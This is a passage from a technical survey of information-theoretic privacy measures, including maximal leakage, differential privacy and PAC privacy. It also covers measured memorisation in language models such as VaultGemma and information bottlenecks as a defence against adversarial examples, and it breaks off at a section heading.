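- The three-bit release always publishes the first three bits of X.

In both cases X fully determines the output, so the mutual information equals the entropy of the output. The all-or-nothing release has 8,192 outputs that reveal X, each with a probability of 1/65,536, and publishes 1 the rest of the time:

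I = 8,192 × (16/65,536) + (7/8) log₂(8/7) = 2 + 0.17 = 2.17 bits

The three-bit release has eight equally likely outputs, so its mutual information is log₂ 8 = 3 bits.

An attacker who sees the all-or-nothing release learns the secret one time in eight. The three-bit release leaves 13 bits unknown, so a guess is right once in 8,192 attempts. The all-or-nothing release therefore gives the attacker about a thousand times the chance of guessing correctly, even though it has less mutual information with the secret. This happens because mutual information depends on the average remaining uncertainty. The all-or-nothing release leaves almost all 16 bits unknown seven times in eight, which keeps its average above 13 bits even though it leaves none unknown the rest of the time.

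### Measures built on guessing

Smith proposed measuring the chance of a correct guess directly. His measure, min-entropy leakage, is the logarithm of the factor by which a release Y raises the chance of guessing X in one try:

log₂ [ Σ_y max_x p(x,y) / max_x p(x) ]

An attacker's chance of guessing correctly is 1/65,536 without the release and 8,193/65,536 with the all-or-nothing release, which includes a small chance of a correct guess when the output is 1. The leakage is log₂ 8,193 = 13.0 bits, compared with 3 bits for the three-bit release, so the ranking is now correct.

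Min-entropy leakage misses information that doesn't change the attacker's best guess. Suppose 10% of patients have a disease, and a hospital's release flags 60% of them and 10% of everyone else. A flag raises the probability of disease from 10% to 40%, but "healthy" is still the best guess for every patient. The attacker is right 90% of the time with or without the release, so the min-entropy leakage is zero.

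Maximal leakage, the measure that Issa and colleagues propose, covers this case. They had side channels in mind, which are signals that a system gives off unintentionally. The timing of packets in a remote login session, for example, depends on what the user types, and an attacker can test a guessed password by trying to log in. Since the designer does not know what the attacker wants, maximal leakage considers every discrete quantity U that depends on the release only through X, and takes the one whose chance of a correct guess rises by the largest factor. There are infinitely many such quantities, but Issa and colleagues prove that the answer is simply

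log₂ Σ_y max_x p(y|x)

where x runs over the values that can occur. For the hospital this gives log₂(0.6 + 0.9) = 0.58 bits, a factor of 1.5. An attacker could achieve that factor by guessing medicines. Suppose that everyone takes one of ten equally common medicines, one of them only for the disease and the other nine only for people without it. The release raises the chance of guessing a patient's medicine from 10% to 15%.

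For a release without randomness, every term in the sum is 1, so maximal leakage is the logarithm of the number of possible outputs. This again gives 13.0 bits for the all-or-nothing release and 3 bits for the other. Rounding incomes into four bands leaks at most 2 bits, whatever the attacker wants to know.

For the lender who approves 60% of one group and 40% of the other, maximal leakage is log₂(0.6 + 0.6) = 0.26 bits, while the mutual information was 0.029 bits. Unlike mutual information, maximal leakage does not fall when the disadvantaged group shrinks, because it depends on which groups exist and not on their size. This makes it harder to estimate, and Issa and colleagues prove that the number of samples needed grows without limit as the rarest value of X becomes rarer.

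Maximal leakage is provably never smaller than mutual information, and it can exceed it by any factor. A designer who keeps maximal leakage low therefore keeps mutual information low too, but limiting only mutual information may leave maximal leakage high.

An attacker's average error can also be a misleading measure of privacy. Suppose a device tosses a coin to decide whether to publish a string of 16 random bits unchanged or with every bit flipped. Even the best reconstruction gets half the bits wrong on average, the same as guessing without seeing the release. But an attacker who sees the release needs at most two guesses to find the whole string, and the maximal leakage is 15 bits.

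Maximal leakage still averages over outputs, though. For the release that exposes the sex of one random person in 90, it is only log₂(1 + 1/90) = 0.016 bits. Pointwise maximal leakage, which Sara Saeidian and colleagues published in 2023, gives a separate figure for each output y:

log₂ [ max_x p(y|x) / p(y) ]

In the Adult data, 33% of people are women, so the release leaks log₂(1/0.33) = 1.6 bits about a woman whose sex it exposes. The all-or-nothing release leaks 16 bits when it outputs the secret and 0.19 bits when it outputs 1.

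| Measure | What a low value guarantees | Against whom | Average or worst case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Min-entropy leakage | The chance of guessing the whole secret rises by a small factor | An attacker who wants the whole secret and gets one guess | Average over secrets and outputs |
| Maximal leakage | The chance of guessing anything that depends on the secret rises by a small factor | An attacker with any target, even one chosen after seeing the output | Worst case over targets, average over outputs |
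| Pointwise maximal leakage, limited for every output | The same, whichever output occurs | The same | Worst case over targets and outputs, for an assumed distribution of the secret |
| Differential privacy | One person's record has little effect on the probability of any output | An attacker who may know every other record | Worst case over datasets, people and outputs, apart from a small allowance δ |

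### Differential privacy limits mutual information, but not the reverse

Differential privacy needs no assumption about how the data arose. A randomised procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets x and x′ that differ in one person's record, and any set W of outputs,

Pr[M(x) ∈ W] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) ∈ W] + δ

Under differential privacy with δ = 0, one record can make any output at most e^ε times as likely. A small δ, often 0.00001, allows for rare exceptions.

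Suppose survey software sends a person's true yes-or-no answer with probability 3/4 and the opposite answer otherwise. Any reply is at most three times as likely under one true answer as under the other, so ε = ln 3 = 1.10 nats, or 1.58 bits. The maximal leakage is 0.58 bits. If half the population would answer yes, the mutual information is 0.19 bits. Under local differential privacy, where each person's data are randomised separately, ε is always at least as large as the maximal leakage, which is at least as large as the mutual information.

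When a curator holds everyone's records and publishes a statistic or a model, the limit on mutual information depends on the number of records n. Xiao and Devadas (2023), in *PAC Privacy*, cite a result that an ε-differentially private release satisfies

I(X;M(X)) ≤ ½ ε² n² nats

whatever the distribution of the data. If the records are independent, n replaces n². With ε = 0.1 and 1,000 people, the limit is 5,000 nats in general and 5 nats for independent records.

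Low mutual information does not imply differential privacy. Suppose a clinic publishes whether any of its 1,000 patients has a disease that affects one person in a billion. The answer is almost certain to be no, so its entropy, and hence the mutual information between the patient data and the answer, is about 0.00002 bits. But adding one patient with the disease changes the answer from no to yes, so the release does not satisfy (ε, δ)-differential privacy for any finite ε and any δ below 1. Mutual information is low because it gives almost no weight to datasets that include such a patient, even though this patient most needs protection.

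### From a budget in nats to a limit on attacks

PAC privacy, which Xiao and Devadas developed at MIT, is the main attempt to give a limit on mutual information a meaning in terms of attacks. The initials stand for "probably approximately correct", a term from learning theory. The definition describes a game:

1. A curator draws a dataset X from a known distribution and publishes M(X).
2. An attacker who knows the distribution and the procedure M, and has unlimited computing power, makes a guess about X.
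3. A criterion that the curator fixed in advance decides whether the guess succeeds. It might require the exact record, a value within some distance of it, or a correct answer about whether someone is in the dataset.

Let p be the best possible success rate without the release and s the success rate with it. Xiao and Devadas prove that

s ln(s/p) + (1 − s) ln((1 − s)/(1 − p)) ≤ I(X;M(X))

The left-hand side is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between two yes-or-no variables, success with the release and success without it. The proof compares the real case with one in which the attacker receives a release computed from a fresh dataset independent of X. In that second case, the success rate is at most p. The divergence between the joint distributions of X and the release in the two cases is exactly I(X;M(X)). Because the attacker's success is a result of processing X and the release, the data-processing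 inequality implies that the divergence between the success variables cannot be larger.

In the paper's example, every record is one of 100 equally likely values, so a blind guess is right 1% of the time. With a budget of 1 nat, the inequality holds up to s = 0.36. The release may raise the chance of identifying a record from 1% to at most 36%. The same calculation gives the following limits:

| Budget in nats | Highest success rate from a prior of 1% | Highest success rate from a prior of 50% |
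| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 36% | 100% |
| 1/4 | 14% | 84% |
| 1/128 | 2.5% | 56% |
| 1/1,024 | 1.5% | 52% |

Xiao and Devadas show that the limit is lower for a procedure that treats all records alike, such as an average of independent records. It falls from 36% to 17% with 10 records and to 6% with 50. A simpler argument gives even lower limits. The amounts a release reveals about each independent record add up to no more than the total of 1 nat, so with 10 records treated alike it reveals at most 0.1 nats about each, and the theorem gives 8%. But if the attacker already knows the other nine records, as differential privacy assumes, the release can reveal up to 1 nat about the last one, and the limit returns to 36%.

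The theorem implies that the attacker's success rate rises by at most √(I/2), where I is the leakage in nats. This is a quarter of the limit that Makhdoumi and colleagues proved for the privacy funnel. For a leakage of 0.01 bits, the limit falls from 24 percentage points to 6.

However, the theorem still ranks the two releases in Smith's example in the wrong order. If the attacker's chance of guessing correctly is 1/65,536 before the release, the theorem limits it afterward to about 18% for the all-or-nothing release and about 24% for the three-bit release. Both limits are correct, but the true chances are 12.5% and 0.012%, so a designer who chose the release with the lower limit would choose the more dangerous one.

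### Setting the noise by simulation

To stay within a budget, the curator adds Gaussian noise to the output. If the output is a single number whose variance across possible datasets is V, and the noise has variance σ², then

I ≤ ½ ln(1 + V/σ²) ≤ V/(2σ²)

so σ² = V/(2B) keeps the leakage within a budget of B nats. For outputs with many components, Xiao and Devadas use a matrix version of this formula, which puts more noise in the directions where the output varies more. Their algorithm draws many datasets from the assumed distribution, runs the procedure on each and measures how much the outputs vary. It treats the procedure as a black box, so nobody has to prove anything about the code.

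Differential privacy, by contrast, requires a limit on how much one record could change the output in the worst case. For many procedures, including the training of ordinary neural networks, nobody knows a tight limit. The usual remedy is to restrict each record's influence and add noise at every training step, which reduces accuracy.

Xiao and Devadas compared the two approaches on the average of a random half of CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small colour photographs. With a budget of 1 nat, their algorithm needed noise with an average length of 0.28, while a guarantee that holds for any possible images needed an average length of 17.7, 63 times as much. They also trained a small neural network on half of the MNIST digits and added enough noise to its 24,790 parameters to keep the leakage to 1 nat. Accuracy fell only from 94.8% to 93.5%.

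However, a budget of 1 nat is too large to protect against membership inference. When half the pool is in the training data, the attacker starts with a 50% chance of being right about any one person, and the theorem then allows a success rate of 100%, because learning one yes-or-no fact takes only ln 2 = 0.69 nats. In the photograph experiment, each photograph entered the sample independently, so the leakages about the 60,000 individual memberships add up to at most 1 nat, and the typical photograph is safe. But the theorem does not rule out that one unusual photograph accounts for most of the leakage.

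### Residual-PAC and the wasted budget

The formula for the noise is exact only if the noisy output has a Gaussian distribution. Suppose a procedure outputs 1 or −1 with equal probability, and the noise has variance 0.01. The formula gives ½ ln 101 ≈ 2.3 nats of leakage, but a variable with two values can leak at most ln 2 ≈ 0.69 nats. A curator who uses the formula would therefore add more noise than the budget requires.

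*Breaking the Gaussian Barrier* (Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2025) proves that the excess of the budget over the true leakage equals the divergence between the true distribution of the noisy output and a Gaussian with the same mean and covariance. This excess can change with the budget, so raising the budget sometimes lowers the true leakage. Zhang and Vorobeychik warn against comparing two procedures by their budgets alone, because the same budget can correspond to different amounts of leakage.

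Zhang and Vorobeychik's alternative, Residual-PAC privacy, measures the uncertainty that remains about the data after the release, H(X|M(X)). Kumar and colleagues' leakage score is based on the same quantity with the sign reversed. Zhang and Vorobeychik subtract the entropy of a fixed reference distribution from H(X|M(X)), which removes the earlier score's dependence on units.

The method sets the noise by training two models against each other. One chooses the noise and is trained to keep it small, and the other, a decoder, is trained to recover the data from the noisy output. Training penalises the noise model if the decoder's error departs from a target. In tests on four image and text datasets, this method used less noise than the original one at every budget and gave more accurate predictions. On two small datasets, it also used less noise than differential privacy when both were set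 to the same limit on membership inference.

The original formula wastes part of the budget but gives a true upper bound on the leakage. The trained version, like MINE, can understate the leakage if its decoder is weak.

### A million private predictions

Both versions so far concern a single release or a planned series, but customers who pay for access to a model choose each question after seeing the previous answers. Suppose an attacker has narrowed 128 equally likely candidate datasets down to two. The attacker can then ask a question whose answer is 1 for one of the two and 0 for every other dataset. The variance of the answer across all 128 candidates is 0.008, so the curator adds little noise. But the variance across the remaining two is 0.25, so the leakage can be about 32 times the budget.

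Zhu, Sridhar and Devadas (2026), in *Private Prediction via PAC Privacy*, solve this problem by having the curator keep track of what the attacker could have worked out:

1. The curator draws 128 random subsets of the training pool, with each record in exactly 64 of them, and trains a model on each.
2. The curator picks one subset at random. This choice is the secret, and the model trained on it answers every query.
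3. For each query, the curator measures how much the 128 models disagree, giving more weight to the subsets that the attacker would now consider more likely, and sets the noise accordingly.
4. The curator publishes the class with the highest noisy score and updates the weights by Bayes' rule.

Zhu and colleagues prove that the leakage after T queries is then at most T times the budget per query, however cleverly the attacker chooses them. With 2⁻³² nats per query, a million queries use 0.00023 nats, and the success rate of membership inference is at most 51.08%. The models remained useful:

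| Dataset | Trained on the whole pool | Trained on half, no noise | Trained on half, 2⁻³² nats per query |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Census income, 2 classes | 87.39% | 87.17% | 85.84% |
| CIFAR-10, 10 classes | 97.37% | 95.80% | 87.79% |
| CIFAR-100, 100 classes | 84.02% | 77.79% | 56.11% |
| IMDb film reviews, 2 classes | 87.10% | 85.13% | 69.10% |

Once the privacy budget is small, its exact size hardly affects accuracy. On CIFAR-10, accuracy is 87.90% at 2⁻¹⁶ nats per query and 87.79% at 2⁻³², a budget 65,536 times smaller. This is probably because the method has only two modes at these budgets. When all 128 models agree, it adds no noise because there is no disagreement to hide. When even one differs, the noise is thousands of times larger than the difference between the classes, so the published answer is close to a random choice among the classes that received votes. Customers would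 get reliable answers to easy questions and almost arbitrary ones to hard questions, and they would have no way to tell which they had received.

In a test of attacks on CIFAR-10, the attacker used the best possible decision rule but chose the queries at random. At 2⁻³² nats per query, the attack did no better than chance. At 2⁻²⁰, the theoretical limit on accuracy after a million queries was 100%, but the attack was right only 52.5% of the time. Better-chosen queries might make the attack more accurate.

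Zhu and colleagues also used 210,000 private predictions to label public images, then trained a new model on the 84,295 images that passed a confidence test. The model reached 91.86% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and its owner can publish it without further leakage. An attacker guessing whether a particular record was in the private training data would be right at most 50.49% of the time.

They point out that the best differentially private model trained on CIFAR-10 without public data reaches 72.32% accuracy at ε = 1, which caps an attacker's chance of correctly guessing membership at 73%. That model's parameters are public and anyone can query it without limit, so it is fairer to compare the new model with differentially private training that also uses public images, which reaches 94.7% accuracy at ε = 1.

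### A database that adds the noise itself

PAC privacy has also been applied to databases. An earlier system, PAC-DB, ran each query on 128 random halves of the data and set the noise from the variation in the results, which took more than a hundred times as much computation as an ordinary query. *SIMD-PAC-DB* (Battiston, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) needs only one run and about twice the computation of an ordinary query. It converts each customer's identifier into 64 pseudo-random bits, 32 of them ones, and uses each bit to determine whether the customer belongs to one of 64 samples. The database then computes all 64 results in a single pass. The system rejects queries that would return customers' data directly. The formal analysis does not cover the step that filters rows after the database has computed totals.

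Battiston and colleagues state that a total budget of 1/4 nat limits an attacker's chance of guessing membership correctly to about 84%, and that a budget of 1/128 nat limits it to 53%. The first figure is right, but the theorem gives 56% for the second.

A more serious problem is that the database can reshuffle the samples for every query, so that the budget applies to each query rather than the whole session. Zhu and colleagues warn against this kind of resampling, although Zhu co-wrote both papers. If each query uses a fresh random half of the data, a given customer has a 99.9% chance of having been in at least one sample after ten queries. An attacker who guesses that the customer's data contributed to the answers will almost always be right, so a limit on how far the attacker can improve on 99.9% gives no useful protection. The per-query guarantee still holds, but it only limits how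 well an attacker can guess who was in that query's sample.

### What the guarantee depends on

Xiao and Devadas acknowledge that PAC privacy does not apply when the curator cannot simulate the data. A hospital, for example, rarely knows the distribution its patients come from. The usual solution is to create a known distribution by taking a random half of the records, as all of these systems do. The guarantee then holds, but it protects only information about which records were chosen.

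The success rate is also an average over datasets and outputs. With 128 equally likely subsets, fully revealing the secret choice leaks ln 128 = 4.85 nats. A total budget of 0.00023 nats would therefore permit a system that revealed it in about one run in 21,000. The δ in differential privacy permits similar rare disclosures, but the curator sets their probability explicitly.

Two guarantees can therefore set the same limit on membership inference and still differ in strength. Zhu and colleagues equate their guarantee with differential privacy at ε = 0.04 and δ = 0.00001, since both give a limit of 51.08%. But the differential privacy guarantee would hold for every possible dataset, including one that contains a very unusual person. Zhu and colleagues describe differential privacy as the stronger guarantee but argue that theirs is more practical.

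A defender of differential privacy can raise a stronger objection, which is that the theorem assumes the attacker already knows everyone in the pool. The attacker wants to find out only which half the curator used, but for most patients the secret is that they are in the hospital's records at all.

Suppose the hospital reports how many patients have a certain disease, using a random half of its records, the noise rule σ² = V/(2B) and a budget of 1/128 nat. If nobody in the pool has the disease, every sample gives a count of 0, so the variance is 0 and the hospital publishes exactly 0, with no noise. If one patient has it, half the samples give 1 and half give 0, so the variance is 0.25 and the noise has a standard deviation of 4. Any published answer other than 0 therefore reveals that someone in the pool has the disease. An attacker who already knows that only one particular patient could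 have it learns that patient's diagnosis. The theorem still holds, since the answer reveals little about which half of the records the hospital used. Differential privacy rules this out because the two pools differ in a single record, and it does not allow the amount of noise to reveal which pool is real.

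## Memorisation in language models counted in bits

Most language models lack the built-in limit on leakage that differential privacy provides, and some can reproduce passages of their training text word for word. Researchers have therefore tried to measure how much training text a trained model has stored. The best-known attempt is *How much can language models memorize?*, which John Morris and colleagues first released in 2025 under a slightly different title.

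### Memorisation as compression

A language model assigns a probability p to any text, and standard coding methods can turn that into a file of about −log₂ p bits. The better the model predicts a text, the shorter the file. A very short file may mean that the model has memorised the text, but it may also mean that the text was easy to predict. To separate the two, Morris and colleagues bring in a reference model, which stands for general knowledge of how such texts arise. For a text x,

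unintended memorisation = −log₂ p_ref(x) + log₂ max(p_ref(x), p_model(x))

Memorisation is the number of bits the trained model saves, when encoding the data, for someone who already has the reference. For a whole dataset, it estimates the conditional mutual information between the data and the trained model, given the reference. Information in the model about the process that generates the data counts as generalisation.

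Suppose a training email contains a four-digit door code. The reference model gives all 10,000 possible codes the same probability, so encoding the right one takes log₂ 10,000 = 13.3 bits. If the trained model gives the right code a probability of 0.9, encoding it takes only 0.15 bits, and the unintended memorisation is 13.1 bits. If the email instead contains the sum 17 × 23 = 391 and both models can multiply, encoding the answer takes no fewer bits with the trained model than with the reference model.

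### A capacity of 3.6 bits per parameter

Morris and colleagues trained hundreds of transformers, the neural networks behind most language models, with between 500,000 and 1.5 billion parameters. They trained some on random sequences of tokens (the units of text a model processes, often parts of words). Random sequences contain no pattern to generalise from, so every bit saved is memorisation. As the dataset grew, total memorisation rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter, which the researchers take as the model's capacity. Storing each parameter in 32 bits instead of 16 raised the figure only from 3.51 to 3.83.

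For a model with a billion parameters, the capacity is

1,000,000,000 × 3.6 = 3.6 billion bits, or 450 megabytes.

If ordinary text takes about 3 bits per token under a good reference model, a billion-parameter model with a capacity of 3.6 billion bits could store at most about 1.2 billion tokens word for word. Google trained Gemma 2 27B on 13 trillion tokens. A billion-parameter model trained on the same data could memorise at most about one part in 11,000 of it.

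In the experiments on real text, unintended memorisation grew until the data filled the models' capacity, then fell as the models began to generalise. The 2025 version called this point "grokking", a term for a delayed switch from memorising to generalising.

The same ratio of capacity to data predicts how well membership inference works. Morris and colleagues fitted an S-shaped curve to the success of an attack that uses how well a model predicts a text to judge whether the text was in its training data. Guessing scores 0.5. For texts of 64 tokens, the attack scores 0.55 at about 33 bits of capacity per text and 0.95 at about 300 bits. The billion-parameter model above would have 0.02 bits per text, so the attack should do no better than guessing on a typical text.

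### Later estimates

Allen-Zhu and Li (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, had found 2 bits of factual knowledge per parameter, even with parameters rounded to 8 bits. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) combines the two results into a range of 2 to 4 bits and uses factual recall to estimate the size of models whose makers do not disclose it.

Three other studies used small transformers and random data. In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song and Ye (2026) applied Morris and colleagues' method to random labels. In *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) searched for the smallest model that could learn a set of random facts perfectly. In *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026) used random 100-bit strings, some of which appeared far more often than others.

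| Study | What counts as stored | Bits per parameter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Morris and colleagues | Every bit saved, including partial knowledge | 3.6 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Facts about invented people and the like | 2 |
| Basareh and colleagues | Only datasets recalled without error | 2.04 to 2.19 |
| Song and Ye | Every bit saved | 0.785 |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Strings with 90% of the bits predicted correctly | 0.5 to 1 |

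Nguyen and colleagues confirm that capacity grows in proportion to the number of parameters. Basareh and colleagues dispute this, but the disagreement depends partly on which parameters one counts. Their models include a table with one row of numbers for each entity and relation. For the largest dataset, of 49,920 facts, the smallest successful model had about 316,000 parameters in this table and 4,617 outside it. The facts amount to 49,920 × log₂ 16,640, or about 700,000 bits. That is 2.18 bits per parameter with the table included and 152 without it. No 32-bit number can hold 152 bits, so the table must store much of the information. With the table included, bits per parameter level off as the dataset grows, which is close to the proportional growth others found.

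Their criticism of earlier training methods is more serious. When they tuned only the learning rate and batch size, as they say earlier studies did, their models needed many more parameters to store the same facts. They also point out that with a fixed number of training steps, as in Morris and colleagues' experiments, a model sees each item less often as the dataset grows. The figure of 3.6 bits per parameter is therefore what models stored under one training procedure, and they might store more under another. The only firm upper limit available to an auditor is the size of the parameters, usually 16 bits each.

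Song and Ye's results complicate the claim that models fill their capacity with memorised data before they generalise. They trained transformers on division in modular arithmetic, where a single rule gives every answer. Some small models learned the rule at once, although they had room to memorise all the training answers. In Song and Ye's explanation, the outcome depends on whether a model finds the rule or memorises the answers first. By their fitted formula, memorising random data takes about 37 passes through the data if it fills a tenth of the model's capacity and about 3,100 if it fills half, and a small model can find the rule sooner than that.

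How fast a model memorises also matters for privacy, because developers often assume that it will not memorise a text it sees only once. Nguyen and colleagues found that models memorise faster with practice. When they replaced all the training strings with new ones halfway through, the models learned the new set faster than they had learned the old one. Each string was only 100 random bits, much simpler than a medical record, but the largest one-layer model, with 57 million parameters, memorised some of the new strings after seeing them once.

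### VaultGemma's guarantee and the unit it protects

Training with differential privacy limits how much each text can influence the model, instead of measuring total memorisation. In September 2025 Google released VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter model that was then the largest open model trained this way from scratch. According to the technical report, *VaultGemma* (2025), the developers trained it on the same data as Gemma 2 27B and added noise at every step.

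The guarantee is ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰, so the factor e^ε is at most 7.4. An attacker who starts with a 50% chance of guessing whether a sequence was in the training data can be right at most 88% of the time. Developers usually set δ well below one divided by the number of records. Here, 13 trillion tokens make about 12.7 billion sequences, and δ times that number is 1.4. This δ alone would formally permit a procedure that published one or two sequences, although adding Gaussian noise does not fail in that way.

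The guarantee protects a sequence of 1,024 tokens, not a person or a document. The developers split long documents across several sequences and packed short ones together. Some documents appear up to seven times, and the guarantee treats each copy as a separate unit. For seven copies of the same sequence, the factor of 7.4 becomes e¹⁴, or 1.2 million, which is too large to be a useful limit.

In *VaultGemma*, Google's announcement of the model, Sinha and McKenna (2025) write that the model "essentially does not know" a fact that occurs in a single sequence, but can generally provide one that occurs in many. They add that protecting each user would be better where developers can tell which data belong to whom. Google DeepMind says on its *VaultGemma* product page that the model "helps ensure privacy compliance", but a person mentioned on twenty web pages gets much less protection than the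 stated ε suggests.

The guarantee also puts no useful limit on total memorisation. If one ignores δ and treats the sequences as independent, the ½ε²n limit on mutual information is about 37 billion bits, more than twice what a billion 16-bit parameters can hold.

### What the guarantee costs

| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B, not private | GPT-2 1.5B, from 2019 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TriviaQA, general knowledge | 11.2% | 39.8% | 6.0% |
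| ARC-E, easy science questions | 51.8% | 71.3% | 51.1% |
| HellaSwag, choosing a sensible continuation | 39.1% | 61.0% | 47.9% |

VaultGemma's developers compare its usefulness to that of non-private models from about five years earlier. The loss of usefulness is largest on general knowledge, as one would expect from a method that stops a model from learning facts that appear in few sources.

The model can make incorrect claims about things it failed to learn, instead of leaving them out. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, had several models write encyclopaedia articles and used an automated checker to compare each claim with the real article. On science topics, 39.5% of VaultGemma's claims were correct, against 50.4% for Gemma 3 1B. Gemma 2 2B, which was trained on the same data mixture as VaultGemma but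 is twice its size, scored 50.3%.

Ramesh and colleagues also trained the small model GPT-2 on invented facts. When ε was 13 or below, the model learned none of them, even those that appeared 900 times during training. VaultGemma has clearly learned many facts. It probably needs far fewer repetitions relative to its size, because its training averages the noise over batches of about 518,000 sequences.

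### Testing VaultGemma for memorised text

Google's developers took about a million samples from the training data, gave the model the first 50 tokens of each and checked whether it produced the next 50. They found no exact or near matches, while every earlier Gemma model had produced some. This is good evidence that verbatim memorisation is rare. But even if the samples were fully random, finding no matches in a million would be compatible with a rate of three in a million, or about 38,000 of the 12.7 billion sequences.

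Diwan, Wang and Alabi tested harder cases in *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, using 14,460 passages that occur at least five times in the Pile, a public collection of training text. VaultGemma completed 7.6% of them exactly, compared with 10.9% for Gemma 2 2B. With five attempts per passage, the rates rose to 9.8% and 13.6%. In one case VaultGemma supplied the second half of a SHA-1 hash, a 40-character string used to identify a file. That half contains 80 bits that no general rule would predict.

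Diwan and colleagues acknowledge that these results do not contradict the guarantee, which does not cover repeated text. They also could not check whether the passages were in VaultGemma's training data. In a separate test, 2 of 200 simple prompts produced contact details that matched real people, but they say this is not calibrated evidence of memorisation.

*Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) proposes setting the threshold for each passage by scoring similar texts that were not in the training data, so that predictable text does not count as memorised. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) treats extraction as a symptom of memorisation. A failed extraction does not rule out memorisation, because a model can store a text that no tester's prompt brings out. For models trained on DNA, *Quantifying Memorization and Privacy Risks in Genomic Language Models*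 (2026) recommends using several kinds of test, because a model can look safe on one and be vulnerable on another.

### Whose data the bits describe

Morris and colleagues measure capacity and do not offer their figure as a privacy guarantee. A privacy officer can still infer from it that a model much smaller than its training data cannot have memorised most of that data. But a total of 3.6 billion bits could mean 0.28 bits from each of 12.7 billion sequences, which would be harmless in most cases, or 1.2 million sequences stored word for word and nothing from the rest.

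Real models memorise some training texts more than others. Morris and colleagues scored individual texts and found that those with rare words tended to be the most memorised. Most of the top 20 contained Japanese, Chinese or Hebrew. When a dataset is mainly English, people who write in other languages may therefore face more risk than average memorisation suggests.

The number of bits memorised is also a poor guide to harm. A named person's HIV status is at most 1 bit, and a ten-digit telephone number is about 33. Memorising a public-domain poem of 1,000 tokens might take 3,000 bits but would expose nobody's private information.

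Facts that appear in many documents cause a different problem, because the reference model may have learned them too. Suppose that forty news articles mention a local councillor's epilepsy, and that a trained model completes a sentence about her health correctly with probability 0.9. If the reference model's training data never mentioned her and it gives the right word a probability of 0.01, the unintended memorisation is 6.5 bits. If the reference model was trained on the same articles and also gives 0.9, the unintended memorisation is zero, although the trained model is just as likely to reveal her diagnosis. The 80 bits for the SHA-1 hash would also fall to zero if the reference model's training data contained enough copies of it.

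This does not matter when measuring capacity on random data, because the true source is known and no reference model has to be trained. But an auditor who wanted to measure how much a model reveals about the councillor would need a reference model trained without any document that mentions her, and a different one for every other person in the data.

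## Compressed representations and robustness to adversarial inputs

Some researchers have tried to make classifiers more robust to adversarial examples by limiting the information a classifier holds about the input it is processing. An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered slightly so that a classifier gets it wrong. Changing each pixel of a photograph by 3% of its range, which people barely notice, can make an ordinary classifier mistake a truck for a frog. Resistance to such attacks is part of the technical robustness recommended in the European guidelines.

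### Keeping the label and discarding the rest

The information bottleneck, which Naftali Tishby and colleagues proposed in 1999, chooses a representation Z of the input X that maximises

I(Y;Z) − β I(X;Z)

where Y is the label to predict. The first term rewards information about the label and the second penalises information about the input. The parameter β sets the price of each bit. Suppose there are ten equally common classes of image and β is 0.1. A representation that contains the class and nothing else scores 3.32 − 0.1 × 3.32 = 2.99. One that also contains 20 bits about the background scores 3.32 − 0.1 × 23.32 = 0.99. If β is above 1, the best choice is to keep nothing, because by the data-processing inequality Z can never contain more information about the label than about the input.

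The argument for compression as a defence is that an attacker's small changes mostly affect details irrelevant to the label, so a representation that discards those details should prevent the changes from affecting the decision. *The Conditional Entropy Bottleneck* (2020) hypothesizes that models fail on unfamiliar inputs partly because they retain "too much" information about their training data.

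### The first results

Alemi, Fischer and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck*, made the method practical for neural networks. For an image x with label y, training minimises

−ln q(y|Z) + β D_KL(p(Z|x) ‖ q(Z))

The encoder turns the image into the mean and spread of a Gaussian distribution and draws Z from it. The decoder q(y|Z) then predicts the label. The divergence gives the same upper bound on I(X;Z) as in the later bottlenecks for privacy and fairness. Because Z is random, a small change to the image has little effect on the prediction unless it shifts Z by a large enough amount relative to the noise.

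On MNIST, the bottleneck reduced the error rate from 1.38% to 1.13%, and the best models kept between 10 and 100 bits about each image. Alemi and colleagues then tested the models against an attack that searches for the smallest effective change to an image. The attack reduced an ordinary network's accuracy to 0%, while bottleneck models with a suitable β were much more accurate.

They also tested ImageNet, a collection of about a million photographs in 1,000 classes, using features that an existing network had already computed. The bottleneck model reached 80.12% accuracy with about 45 bits per image. With β set to zero, the same model kept over 10,000 bits per image and reached 78.87%. The attack altered 30 photographs so that the models would classify them as soccer balls. It succeeded every time against the ordinary network and 17 times against the bottleneck model, where the average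 change to the image had to be nearly seven times as large. The attack also made the bottleneck model misclassify the other 13 photographs as something else, so it caused an error on all 30.

Fischer and Alemi (2020), in *CEB Improves Model Robustness*, reported stronger results with a variant called the conditional entropy bottleneck. Since Z depends only on X, the information about the input splits into two parts:

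I(X;Z) = I(Y;Z) + I(X;Z|Y)

Only the second part is superfluous, so the variant minimises

−I(Y;Z) + e^(−ρ) I(X;Z|Y)

A lower ρ means more compression. This is the same problem in another form, but it permits a tighter variational bound.

The natural comparison is with adversarial training, the standard defence, which generates adversarial examples during training and teaches the model to classify them correctly. It usually costs accuracy on unaltered images. Fischer and Alemi compared the two approaches on CIFAR-10:

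| Attack | Ordinary network | Bottleneck models | Adversarially trained network |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 94.4% | 93.9% to 95.1% | 87.3% |
| 20 steps, each pixel changes by at most 8/255 | 8% | Many above the adversarially trained network | 45.8% |
| 20 steps, limited total change | 66% | Over 80% | 45.7% |

The bottleneck appeared to make networks more robust than adversarial training did, without any loss of accuracy, but in hindsight there were two warning signs. First, in the last row, a network with no defence outperformed the adversarially trained one by 20 points. Fischer and Alemi took this to mean that adversarial training does not generalise to new kinds of attack, but it could also mean that the attack was weak. Second, the results depended on leaving out batch normalisation, a common step that rescales the values inside a network. With it, the bottleneck models rarely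 exceeded 10% accuracy under the pixel-limited attack.

### The re-test

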